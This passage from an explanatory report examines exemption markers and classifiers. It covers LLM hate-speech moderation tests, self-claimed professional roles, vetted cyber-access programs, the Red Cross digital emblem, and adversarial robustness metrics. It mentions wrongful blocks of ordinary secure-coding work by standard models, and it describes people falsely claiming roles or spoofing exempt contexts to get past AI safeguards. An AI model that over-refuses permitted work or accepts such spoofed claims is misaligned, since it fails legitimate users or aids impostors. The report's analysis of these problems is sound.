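Newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran the suite on four models in September 2026, and each averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and permitted cases. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of 173 quotations (16%), even though it recognized in its explanations that the text was quoting someone. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training and could do worse on new posts.

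Wang and Song also used 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanations tended to describe hostility toward women as personal dislike, but the same words about another group as an attack on that group. These errors occur at the first step, when the model checks for a violation, before it considers any exemption.

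Giving the models a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably close the gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 then missed more hate against immigrants, sometimes citing that omission as the reason. A platform that writes down its rules may therefore lose protections the model applied without being told, and gain little where the model already misreads a category.

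Some apparent errors are disagreements about the rule. All four models failed on the same 26 cases, and 24 of these contained abuse that HateCheck labels as not hateful because the abuse doesn't target a protected group. A platform that bans all personal abuse would count the models' answers as correct.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested exceptions more directly in *SafePyramid*. They paired 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with written policies and asked models to list every rule that each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in 35.3% when the policies also contained exceptions and conditions. With these more complex policies, most models made most of their errors on the exceptions. One common error, which could help someone spoof an exempt context, was to apply an exception because a single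 phrase seemed to fit it, while overlooking details that ruled it out.

An exact match is hard to achieve when a typical conversation breaks about six rules. The policies with exceptions were also nearly twice as long, which could explain part of the drop. GPT-5.5's score on these policies rose to 51.5% when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. Platforms could therefore check each exception separately instead of asking for one verdict on the whole policy.

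Most of these tests are in English. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages, using some test cases that people write and check and others that language models help draft.

### Wrongful removal and wrongful approval

Real services make both errors, in very different proportions. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows results for three of the services. The explicit posts come from a collection of long online comments, and the implicit ones come from a partly machine-written collection that mostly avoids slurs.

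| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless comments flagged | Implicit hate missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Google's service caught nearly all the explicit hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In a balanced set of 400 statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385. Hartmann and colleagues found that group terms such as "black" often raised scores by themselves across the services. The services also tended to flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

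Perspective's high miss rate is partly due to its threshold. Given a random hateful statement and a random harmless one from the implicit collection, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but also wrongly removed more harmless statements.

If a system's scores don't separate reclaimed uses of a slur from other uses, no threshold will. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by at least five members of the relevant community. The systems' overall agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always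 answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly every system.

Most of the models were old by late 2026, and one, WildGuard, was built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The task may also have been impossible in some cases, because the labelers were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a post alone often doesn't show. Adding a sentence to one model's policy saying that reclaimed use is allowed lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This prevented some wrongful removals but made it easier for abuse to get through.

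The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta wrongly removed, only one of them in English. They included a podcast clip in which a drag queen used a Greek slur about herself, and a Hindi video about a Dalit revolutionary whose name contains a reclaimed caste term. Meta restored all five after the Board raised them. The Board chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Meta now lets users add context when they appeal, but the Board also wants Meta to prioritize human review of appeals based on an exception.

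*Meta allows more nudity in a medical context* (Saliou, 2022) lists removals of breast cancer campaigns in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021. In one case, the Oversight Board found that a post fell "squarely within the health-related exception", which Meta had failed to apply, according to the decision's text on CYRILLA. A later Oversight Board decision criticized the exceptions themselves. Some required moderators to assess the extent and nature of visible scarring after surgery, which the Board considered unworkable. It also found that the nudity rules created greater barriers for women, trans people and non-binary people.

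Wrongly removing exempt posts can also protect the speech those posts challenge. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites reports from marginalized users that platforms removed their posts discussing hate speech while leaving the hate speech up.

### "I'm a nurse"

AI assistants have to judge people's roles as well as their words. A doctor, a virologist or a security engineer may have a good reason to ask a question that an assistant would not answer for a stranger. The simplest way to signal such a role is to type a claim like "I'm a nurse".

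A sender's claim to hold a relevant job is weak evidence because anyone can type it and lying rarely carries a penalty. If professionals and impostors send a certain request equally often, and 90% of the professionals and 80% of the impostors make the claim, it raises the chance that the sender is a professional only from 50% to 53%. As with the disguised trucks, rewarding the claim more generously would attract more impostors.

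A 53% chance may still be enough if F, the harm from a false exemption, is small. An assistant can tell someone who claims to be a nurse the usual dose of a common medicine, because anyone can read it on the packet. If the person asks for a working tool for breaking into computers, F is much larger and 53% is too low.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, follows similar reasoning. It tells the model to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and to look for the best response across all of them. It allows more latitude on questions about maximum medication doses given good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people claim such roles falsely to get around safeguards. A hospital that builds a service on such a model could provide better evidence than its users' claims, since it can control who logs in.

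### Applying for access

In cybersecurity, AI developers have begun to require an application instead of relying on a user's typed claim about their role. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw also help someone exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of freer access. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. In an example OpenAI published, its standard GPT-5.5 model refuses to help test a fix for a known flaw, and a message directs the user to apply.

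OpenAI's program began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, describes it as a photo of a government ID, processed by Persona, which also handles OpenAI's age appeals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added higher levels for people who give further proof that they defend systems, and that companies can request access for whole teams. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login key tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes it harder to take over a vetted account with a stolen password.

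The main argument for vetting is that it is much harder for impostors to pass than for professionals. Suppose equal numbers of each apply, and 90% of professionals and 5% of impostors get through. An approved user then has a 95% chance of being a professional, compared with 53% for someone who only types a claim. The developer also knows whom to ban or report if an approved user causes harm, which raises the expected penalty for lying. Vetting also lets the developer set a cautious threshold for the public without denying its best tools to defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

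The other 10% of professionals in this example are missed exemptions. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI members without a passkey go back to standard access, and that the company is tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". Defenders in those places may be shut out even if their work is honest. Students, hobbyists and researchers who work under a pseudonym are also likely to struggle, because they have no employer to vouch for them or don't want to hand over an ID. Newcomers faced a similar drawback in the hiring studies.

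Exclusion matters more when the standard model refuses many requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still working to reduce wrongful blocks on secure coding, which is ordinary work for many programmers who would not think to apply to a security program.

Vetting becomes more contentious when a government decides who qualifies. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic had taken two models offline two weeks earlier to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Nationality is easy to check but is weak evidence of whether someone defends or attacks computers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*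 later described uncertainty about a federal "trusted partner" program that gives companies early access to advanced models. Honest applicants who don't know the criteria can't tell what evidence to provide.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, objected that the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model had no factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of the model and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He was criticizing the government's action, but his argument applies to any vetting. If attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, vetting inconveniences defenders and stops few attacks. The value of vetting therefore depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than the models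 anyone can use, and should be reassessed as those models catch up.

Even a well-run vetting program can't show what a user will do with an answer. It can use an ID to check who someone is, an employer's letter to check where they work, and a passkey to check that the person logging in has the right device, but a vetted user can still pass the answers to someone else.

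## Markers that prove who issued them

The passkeys OpenAI requires from vetted users rely on digital signatures. The same technique can produce an *authenticated marker*, which carries cryptographic proof that a competent authority issued it. Anyone can paint a red cross or type "I'm a nurse", but only the authority can sign a new claim in its own name.

To sign messages digitally, an organization generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to create a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. But an impostor can generate keys as easily as a hospital can, so the check alone doesn't show who owns them. A *certificate* is a signed statement, from someone the reader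 already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular organization. Web browsers come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept, which is how they recognize a bank's real website.

### The Red Cross's digital emblem

Malware spreading through a network can't detect the red cross on a hospital's roof, so in 2020 the ICRC asked researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn for an emblem that programs could read. The ICRC's *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022) describes three options. One put a label in a domain name, such as www.hospital.emblem. Another wrote the protected status into IP addresses. The third, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), used chains of certificates. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose to focus on ADEM, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

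Linker and Basin (2021), who designed ADEM, illustrate it with two imaginary countries at war, Alicetan and Bobania, and a medical charity called the Free Doctors. The Free Doctors first ask each country to confirm that the charity is entitled to protection, then issue the emblems for their own computers. When Alicetan's forces come across one of the charity's servers, they look for Alicetan's own confirmation and can ignore Bobania's, so neither country has to trust the other.

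ADEM therefore has no central authority, unlike the web, where a browser's trusted authorities can certify any site. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal adviser and a technical adviser at the ICRC, think no international body should control the digital emblem, just as none approves each use of the painted one.

Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the details. For a hospital run by the Free Doctors, the procedure would be:

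1. The Free Doctors generate a main key, called a root key, and obtain a web certificate that ties it to their website. The certificate has to appear in public logs, so the charity can't later deny having used the key.
2. Alicetan and Bobania each sign an *endorsement* of the key. An endorsement can limit the emblems it covers, for example to certain addresses or to a maximum lifetime.
3. The Free Doctors sign an emblem that lists the hospital's domain names or addresses and the dates between which the emblem is valid.
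4. The hospital distributes the emblem and the endorsements over ordinary internet channels, such as the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
5. Before attacking, Alicetan's program fetches them. It checks the signatures and dates, makes sure the emblem stays within the endorsements' limits, and looks for an endorsement from an authority that Alicetan trusts.

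The program grades the emblem instead of returning a yes or no. The best grade requires an endorsement from a trusted authority. An emblem that only the Free Doctors vouch for gets a lower grade, and one with a valid signature but no named organization gets a lower grade still. Linker includes this last kind for emergencies, when a medical team can pass on its public key but has no time to set up the rest. He strongly advises against accepting such an emblem unless the checker has confirmed the key another way.

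An emblem covers everything that outsiders can reach at the listed address. Linker and Basin give the example of a server that hosts both a hospital's website and a chat service used by terrorists. ADEM's rules forbid marking such a server, but a signature can't stop the hospital from marking it anyway.

### Tests and standards in 2026

The ICRC presented a prototype on July 9, 2026, at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies had already tried it, and that further testing and refinement will take several years. According to Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, the next phase has to test under real conditions whether organizations can deploy the emblem and whether others can find and verify it.

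Armed forces have also tried a prototype of the emblem, first in a 2025 military exercise with NATO, according to *The Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2026). That may have been Crossed Swords, a cyber exercise with about 240 participants from 40 nations. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) lists ADEM among that year's additions. Neither account reports how often the attacking teams found the emblem or held back because of it.

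The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The charter in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the group to finish the requirements first, then an architecture, then a protocol. The group planned to hold a final round of comments on the requirements in November 2025, but in July 2026 the requirements were still a draft and the only document the group had adopted. The IETF's list from that month includes ADEM's specification as a related proposal, so the eventual standard may differ from ADEM. The first version will cover only things that have a domain name, which leaves out many devices inside a hospital.

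The digital emblem also needs legal recognition. States could provide it by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that once the emblem is part of the law of war, the existing rules against misuse will fully apply to it. That would settle the dispute over whether metadata can count as a protected sign, at least for this marker.

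### Checking an emblem without being noticed

Linker points out that the most important users of the digital emblem, unlike those of most security systems, are the people its owners want to keep out, and that they will look for it only if looking is safe. *Digital Emblems*, the IETF's draft requirements of July 2026 (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), therefore calls for *undetectable validation*. If a hospital could tell that someone was checking its emblem, the check would warn it of a possible attack, and an army that feared giving this warning would attack without checking.

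Undetectable validation is hard because requesting an emblem usually leaves a trace in some server's records. The draft accepts that some parties may notice a check, or that the checker may be hidden among enough other requesters. One more request from Alicetan reveals very little if 10,000 routine scans a day already request a hospital's emblem, but any request would signal a possible attack if only attackers made them.

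The draft also requires emblems for the law of war to be *removable*, because displaying one can attract attacks. After removal, nobody should be able to tell that the emblem was ever there. Letting an emblem expire doesn't meet this requirement, since anyone who finds the expired emblem learns that the server once had one. ADEM's public certificate logs are permanent, so they will always show that the Free Doctors set up a key, but they don't list the servers that the charity marked.

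A third requirement is a way to handle stolen keys. The authority can cancel its approvals, which is called *revocation*, or issue approvals that expire so quickly that cancelling them hardly matters.

A court may want to know whether an attacker could have seen the emblem. The draft describes three levels of *proof of presence* as a possible extension.

| Level | What the record proves | Can the hospital hold it if checks must be undetectable? |
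|---|---|---|
| 1 | The emblem was available and valid at the time of the attack | Yes |
| 2 | The attacker also fetched it | No |
| 3 | The attacker also verified it | No |

Undetectable validation prevents a hospital from recording who checks its emblem, even though such a record could be excellent evidence in court. If Alicetan's program fetched the emblem at 14:03 and wiped the hospital's files at 14:05, the Free Doctors could not prove the fetch, because the hospital would have no record of it.

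Fainchtein and colleagues note that the attacker could keep a private record of fetching the emblem without any conflict. The attacker might use such a record to show that its forces check before they attack, but it has no reason to produce one showing that it saw a valid emblem and attacked anyway.

An independent observer could fetch the emblem every ten minutes and keep a dated log. This is the weakest proof, but it avoids the problem because it doesn't involve the attacker. The log conflicts with removability, though, because anyone who reads it learns which servers used to have emblems, so the observer would have to keep it secret until a court asked for it.

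### What a valid signature is attached to

In the Lieber Institute's scenario, the disguised convoy had digital signatures that matched a register of protected vehicles. Its crews didn't have to break the cryptography. A signature shows that an authority approved a statement, such as "the machine at this address belongs to a hospital", but not which machine is at that address today.

*Binding integrity* means that a valid marker can't be transferred to an unprotected object. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* that ADEM lacks it when the network's operators are dishonest. For example, Bobania could give a hospital server's address to a military server, and Alicetan would then find a valid emblem for the military server.

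A secret key locked inside the hospital server's hardware would prevent that trick, because the military server couldn't produce fresh signatures. But Bobania could then relay the military server's traffic through the hospital's machine, and Alicetan would see only the hospital's machine, with a genuine emblem. Addresses, names and keys are labels that the network's owner can rearrange, so an outsider can't use them to tell which physical device is at the other end.

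Liskij and colleagues want an emblem with three properties:

- Binding integrity: nobody can produce a valid token for an unprotected device.
- *Verification obliviousness*: nobody can detect a check, including the organization that issued the token.
- *Security preservation*: the check doesn't give the attacker any other information about the device.

Their solution assumes that the attacker has already broken into the device and secretly placed a small program there. The attacker can use that program as a reference point, so the task is to prove that the emblem is in the same machine as the program.

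The protected device contains a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of the processor that even the operating system can't read or alter. This environment takes part whenever a program on the device opens a secure connection using TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. When the attacker's program connects to the attacker's server, they agree on a fresh secret. The environment uses the secret to choose a few locations in the program's memory, reads them and condenses the contents into a fingerprint, w. The attacker knows what its own program's memory should contain, so it can calculate the expected fingerprint, w′.

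The attacker now has to find out whether w and w′ match, without learning w if they don't. The calculation uses a public number g and a kind of arithmetic in which it is infeasible to work backward from g^s to s:

1. The sealed part sends a random number u.
2. The attacker picks a secret s and sends v = g^s · u^w′.
3. The sealed part picks a secret t and sends y = g^t and z = v^t · u^(−wt).
4. The attacker checks whether z = y^s.

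Substituting v into z gives z = g^(st) · u^((w′−w)t), while y^s is g^(st). The two are equal only if the second factor is 1, which happens when w = w′. Otherwise that factor hides w, and the attacker learns only that its guess was wrong. The sealed part also signs its answer to show that it belongs to a protected device.

Every TLS connection already begins with an exchange of random-looking numbers, and u and v replace those numbers. The sealed part follows the same steps whoever is at the other end, so neither it nor the hospital's staff can distinguish a check from any other connection.

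Relaying no longer works. Suppose Alicetan's program is on Bobania's military server, and Bobania routes that server's traffic through a protected laptop. The laptop's sealed part can sign an answer, but Alicetan's program isn't in the laptop's memory, so the fingerprints don't match. To cheat, Bobania would have to copy the right pieces of memory to the laptop before the sealed part reads them, without knowing which pieces it will read. Copying everything would amount to running the military software on the laptop. Liskij and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyzes security protocols, to prove binding integrity for a simplified model of the scheme.

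Setting up a connection took about 164 milliseconds in the prototype, instead of 20. Few people would notice the extra delay on a single connection, but a page that opened ten connections one after another would take about 1.4 seconds longer.

The guarantee depends on trusted hardware keeping its keys secret, but researchers have extracted such keys before, and a stolen key would let Bobania clone the token. It also depends on Bobania not discovering Alicetan's program, because Bobania could then stage the conditions for a false match. Some machines can't use the scheme, including rented cloud virtual machines, where many hospitals now keep their systems. The prototype also uses an optional TLS message that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, no longer supports, and it disrupted connections to servers that run OpenSSL. Liskij and colleagues suggest sending the token in another kind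 of message.

Breaking into a computer to check whether it belongs to a hospital may itself be illegal if it does. D'Cunha and Vignati stress that armies must not interfere with the work of medical units, and they count compromising the ICRC's databases as a violation. Liskij and colleagues suggest that organizations use ADEM and the tokens side by side. An army could then look for an ADEM emblem from outside and leave the machine alone if it found one. It would break in only if it found none or had reason to suspect a trick.

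The token identifies only the device, so it remains valid even if a medical officer uses a protected laptop to send artillery coordinates.

### A tag on a truck, a phone lent to a friend

Vehicles have the same weakness. Suppose 100 ambulances carry tags that transmit a signed code, and an enemy with 400 armed trucks captures five of the ambulances. If the enemy can copy the codes, all 400 trucks can transmit a valid one, and only 19% of the vehicles with valid codes will be ambulances (95 of 495). If each tag contains a key that nobody can extract, the enemy can equip only five trucks, and the share rises to 95%. Preventing copies therefore helps a lot, even if crews can still move a tag from one vehicle to another.

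Fainchtein and colleagues mention two ways to tie a tag to an object. A short-range chip can mark whatever it is attached to, but anyone with a screwdriver could move it to something else. The signed statement can instead describe things that an observer can check. For civilian flights, the draft suggests including the aircraft's registration number, flight plan and current position. A statement that an ambulance with a certain number plate will drive between two towns this afternoon would be useless for a truck elsewhere, but an enemy could use it to find the ambulance. The beacon in the cross-frequency emblem, which broadcasts a hospital's position, has the same drawback.

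None of this shows what a marked vehicle or bag contains. The draft discusses diplomatic bags, which customs officers may not open and smugglers have misused. It notes that even the strongest proof of presence can't establish that nobody has tampered with a bag, which takes physical seals or a record of everyone who has handled it. Seals could also protect an ambulance's tag, but they can't guarantee what the ambulance is carrying, because crews have to open the doors all day.

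An age check needs a marker for a person, which a *digital identity wallet* can provide. This phone app stores signed statements from a government or another issuer. A 2024 regulation requires every European Union member state to offer one. A well-designed wallet can show a website the statement "over 18" without a name or date of birth. The phone's security chip holds a private key linked to the statement, and the website sends a random number for the phone to sign with that key, so a copy of the statement is useless on its own.

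But the website receives proof only that an adult's phone was used. An older brother can unlock his phone for a fifteen-year-old, or approve a request that she started on her own computer. The second case is much like relaying traffic through a hospital's laptop. Lending will probably be common, because children in the Internet Matters survey already listed using other people's logins and devices among their main ways around age checks.

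| | Hospital server | Ambulance | Proof of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer signs | This address is protected | This tag belongs to an ambulance | This phone's owner is over 18 |
| How someone transfers it | Reassigns the address or relays traffic | Moves the tag to an armed truck | Lends the phone or approves someone else's request |
| What makes that harder | Trusted hardware in the server | Seals, a signed route and number plate | A face check at each use, limits on reuse |
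| What remains unproven | What staff use the server for | What is inside | Who is looking at the screen afterward |

Each way to stop people from lending credentials has drawbacks. The wallet could compare the user's face with the owner's every time, but that would again require cameras and live-face tests of the kind that Lavermicocca and colleagues often fooled. Or the website could recognize a reused credential and limit how many accounts it can open. This would stop an adult from selling proofs of age in bulk, but not from lending one to a sister. The website would also need a lasting identifier, and websites that receive the same identifier can combine their records to track a person across the internet. Using a separate identifier for each website reduces that risk.

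Even if people can lend their credentials, a wallet makes it harder for a minor to pass as an adult than a date-of-birth field does, because the minor needs a willing adult. A wallet is less useful for protecting a children's chat room, because an adult could borrow a child's credential, possibly from a child in the same household, and a single success may cause severe harm.

### Bad licences, stolen keys and missing emblems

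An authority can approve the wrong organization, by mistake or on purpose. For example, Bobania might endorse its own military headquarters as a clinic. ADEM limits the damage, because Alicetan doesn't have to accept Bobania's endorsements, and the signature is lasting evidence of who made the false claim. The opposite error, failing to recognize an organization that is protected, is harder to fix. Bobania's military hospitals have the same legal protection as the Free Doctors, but Alicetan may refuse to endorse them and distrust everyone who does. Linker and Basin expect countries to accept endorsements from allies and independent organizations as well as their own, but this only works if both sides already trust one of the endorsers.

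Shorter endorsements limit the misuse of stolen keys but make a hospital more likely to lose its valid emblem when it is offline. If an endorsement lasts 30 days and nobody revokes it, a thief may have most of a month to sign false emblems. If it lasts one day, the thief has hours, but a hospital that loses its connection for two days also loses its valid emblem, perhaps during the attack it was meant to deter. Limiting an endorsement to the hospital's own addresses takes little extra work and adds protection, since a thief then has to gain control of one of those addresses too.

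Cost could exclude the units that most need protection. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps protect humanitarian organizations from cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the digital emblem will cost and that some organizations may lack the money or skills to adopt it. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* reports that the project aims for technology simple enough for less well-equipped countries. ADEM's emergency emblems help somewhat, but a few volunteers treating the wounded in a cellar may have no way to tell an enemy army which key is theirs. They can still paint a cross on the door, and the ICRC intends the digital emblem to complement the painted one, but this works only as long as armies continue to respect painted emblems.

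Marking a server also makes it easier to find. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can sometimes make an attack more likely, and Duguin describes state attackers who target humanitarian organizations because they oppose their work. Gisel replies that people might have had the same fear about ambulances when the red cross was adopted in 1864, and that visibility turned out to protect them. He gives no figures, and Danish forces in Afghanistan reached the opposite conclusion about their own war and advised medics to hide the emblem. A painted emblem is also visible only from nearby, whereas a program anywhere could compile a list of every server with a digital one. Such a list would add little about a hospital's public website, which already shows the hospital's name, but it would reveal much more about an unnamed server that stores patients' records. Because the emblems are removable,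 an organization could reasonably mark the website and leave the records server unmarked.

The most serious objection to digital emblems is that armies may treat anything without one as a legitimate target. That would be as wrong in law as it is with painted emblems, and D'Cunha and Vignati say the project will leave the underlying law unchanged. According to Fainchtein and colleagues, most humanitarian medical organizations use their own logos even when they could get permission to display the red cross. Liskij and colleagues say that a failed check on their tokens doesn't show that a device is unprotected, because someone may have interfered with the check.

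Still, an attacker's software may be written to spare whatever has a valid emblem and check nothing else. Suppose a region has 100 hospital networks, and attackers who examine their targets carefully recognize and spare 80 of them. Then 60 hospitals adopt the emblem, and attackers spare all 60. If they examine the other 40 as carefully as before, they spare 32 of those, for a total of 92. If they come to rely on the emblem and recognize only 30% of the unmarked hospitals, they spare 12, for a total of 72. Eight more hospitals would then be attacked than before the emblem was introduced, even though attackers spared every hospital that had one.

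## Measuring the robustness of an exemption classifier

In the last example, the attackers' software would have scored perfectly on a test that covered only hospitals with a digital emblem, even though it failed to recognize most hospitals without one. Once a system is in use, an adversary, rather than a tester, chooses many of the cases it classifies.

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples they set aside during training. Those examples rarely include attacks. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test pictures show disguised trucks, and a classifier takes all 50 for ambulances but gets everything else right. Its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it misses every disguised truck. Gilmer and colleagues warn that errors on set-aside examples may not reveal how a learned classifier will fail. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being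 useful once people use it as a target. In this example, a high ambulance score stops being good evidence of an ambulance once people design trucks to get high scores.

### Four rates

A test of an exemption classifier should measure missed and false exemptions separately, each with and without an adversary. Suppose a laboratory records 1,000 ambulances and 1,000 military trucks. It then covers the emblem on every ambulance, paints one on every truck, and records them again. Real ambulances also have other markers, such as a medical transponder code and a route between hospitals. Classifier A spares a vehicle if it detects any marker, while classifier B requires nearly all of them.

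| Rate | Cases | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exemptions, no adversary | 1,000 ambulances, emblem visible | 50 (5%) | 160 (16%) |
| False exemptions, no adversary | 1,000 trucks, no disguise | 150 (15%) | 40 (4%) |
| Missed exemptions under attack | The same ambulances, emblem covered | 100 (10%) | 760 (76%) |
| False exemptions under attack | The same trucks, emblem painted on | 800 (80%) | 140 (14%) |

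Both classifiers are 90% accurate without an adversary and 55% accurate under attack. But under attack, A spares 800 disguised trucks, while B treats 760 ambulances as unprotected. An ordinary vehicle usually has nearly all the markers of a protected vehicle or none, so requiring one marker works about as well as requiring nearly all of them. Under attack, more vehicles have only some of the markers, and the two rules classify those vehicles differently.

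Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each type of error causes. With M = 20 and F = 1, errors on the attacked vehicles cause a total harm of 2,800 under A and 15,340 under B. With M = 1 and F = 20, the totals are 16,100 under A and 3,560 under B. Testers should publish all four rates, because a buyer who knows only the accuracy can't calculate these totals.

### What to divide by

Classifier B misses 760 of the 1,000 ambulances (76%) when their emblems are covered, but it missed 160 of them even with the emblems visible. If it still misses those 160, covering the emblems changed its answer for 600 of the 840 ambulances it had recognized, or 71%.

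The two denominators can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier C misses 700 ambulances when the emblem is visible, and the same 700 plus 60 more when it is covered. Covering the emblem changed C's answer for 60 of the 300 ambulances it had recognized, or 20%. By that figure C looks far more robust than B, because C recognized few ambulances to begin with. But both miss 760 ambulances under attack, and C is much worse than B when the emblem is visible.

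The rate over all true members measures how likely the system is to miss, for example, an ambulance crew. To help isolate the effect of the attack, an engineer can use the rate over only those members the system classified correctly before it. Publishing the counts lets readers work out both.

Shen and colleagues' conversion rate for disguised faces has a third denominator, the pictures that a model first classified as minors, correctly or not. Depending on the model, that was between 57 and 126 of the 329 pictures. A collection with more older teenagers, the easiest minors to pass off as adults, would probably give a higher rate for the same model. Shen and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the rate "population-agnostic" and directly comparable between studies with different mixes of people.

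### What ISO and NIST measure

Companies that sell checks for a live face often test them using the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), which defines separate error rates for the part that detects presentation attacks and for the whole system.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of attacks of one type that the detector takes for genuine |
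| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of impostors' attacks of one type that the whole system accepts |
| CAPRR (concealer attack presentation reject rate) | Share of concealers' attacks of one type that end in rejection, which may be what the concealer wants |
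| RIAPAR (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) | IAPAR plus the share of genuine users wrongly rejected at the same threshold |

RIAPAR shows when a system stops attacks by rejecting almost everyone. A system that rejected every user would have an IAPAR of zero but a RIAPAR of 100%.

Testers have to calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, such as one kind of mask. In an ISO/IEC example with ten types, System 1 detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of each type. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time. The standard therefore also defines an error rate for the most successful type, which is 100% for System 1 and 15% for System 2. If something else prevents the tenth type of attack, System 1 is the better choice.

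These rates need some adaptation for protected categories. Missing a false beard counts as an APCER error, but the age estimator may still put the wearer at 15, so that the site still recognizes the exemption. The standard defines IAPAR and CAPRR for systems that verify a person's identity, which an age check does not do. Testers of age checks need an equivalent figure, the share of disguised minors who get through the whole check.

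The standard also covers only attacks that take place in front of the camera, not replacement of the camera's signal, which defeated most of the companies in the tests on adult websites. A company could have an APCER of zero for every attack type tested and still be vulnerable to signal replacement.

NIST mainly measures the two rates without an adversary. *daon_001* (2026), its report card for one program, uses four sets of photographs: visa pictures, police mugshots, pictures from immigration offices and webcam pictures from border crossings. It reports the average error, the share of people of a given age who pass or fail at each threshold, and results by age, sex, region of birth and image resolution, but no measure of attacks. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a card from May, describes the same four sets.

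The August 2025 edition of NIST's main report says the evaluation does not measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics or other presentation attacks. Hanaoka and colleagues also exclude interactive sessions, where a person can present their face again after failing. NIST tests presentation attack detection in a separate program, which Hanaoka (2025) lists in the presentation *FATE*. A buyer can look up a score from each program, but the two scores don't show how well an age estimator and a detector would work together on a teenager in makeup.

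In *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025) explain that NIST's age estimation evaluation is mainly about people who cooperate with the camera, is not a certification and sets no minimum accuracy. A company with a good NIST result has shown that its program estimates the ages of cooperative people well, but a regulator who wants to know how it performs on uncooperative people has to ask for another test.

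### Designing the test

The test plan should begin by describing what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can change, how much it can spend and how many times it can try. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of knowledge, from having the whole model and its training data to only being able to submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. For the ambulance recognizer, the plan might assume an adversary with a captured copy of the software, $500 of paint and canvas for each truck, and one chance to get past the weapon.

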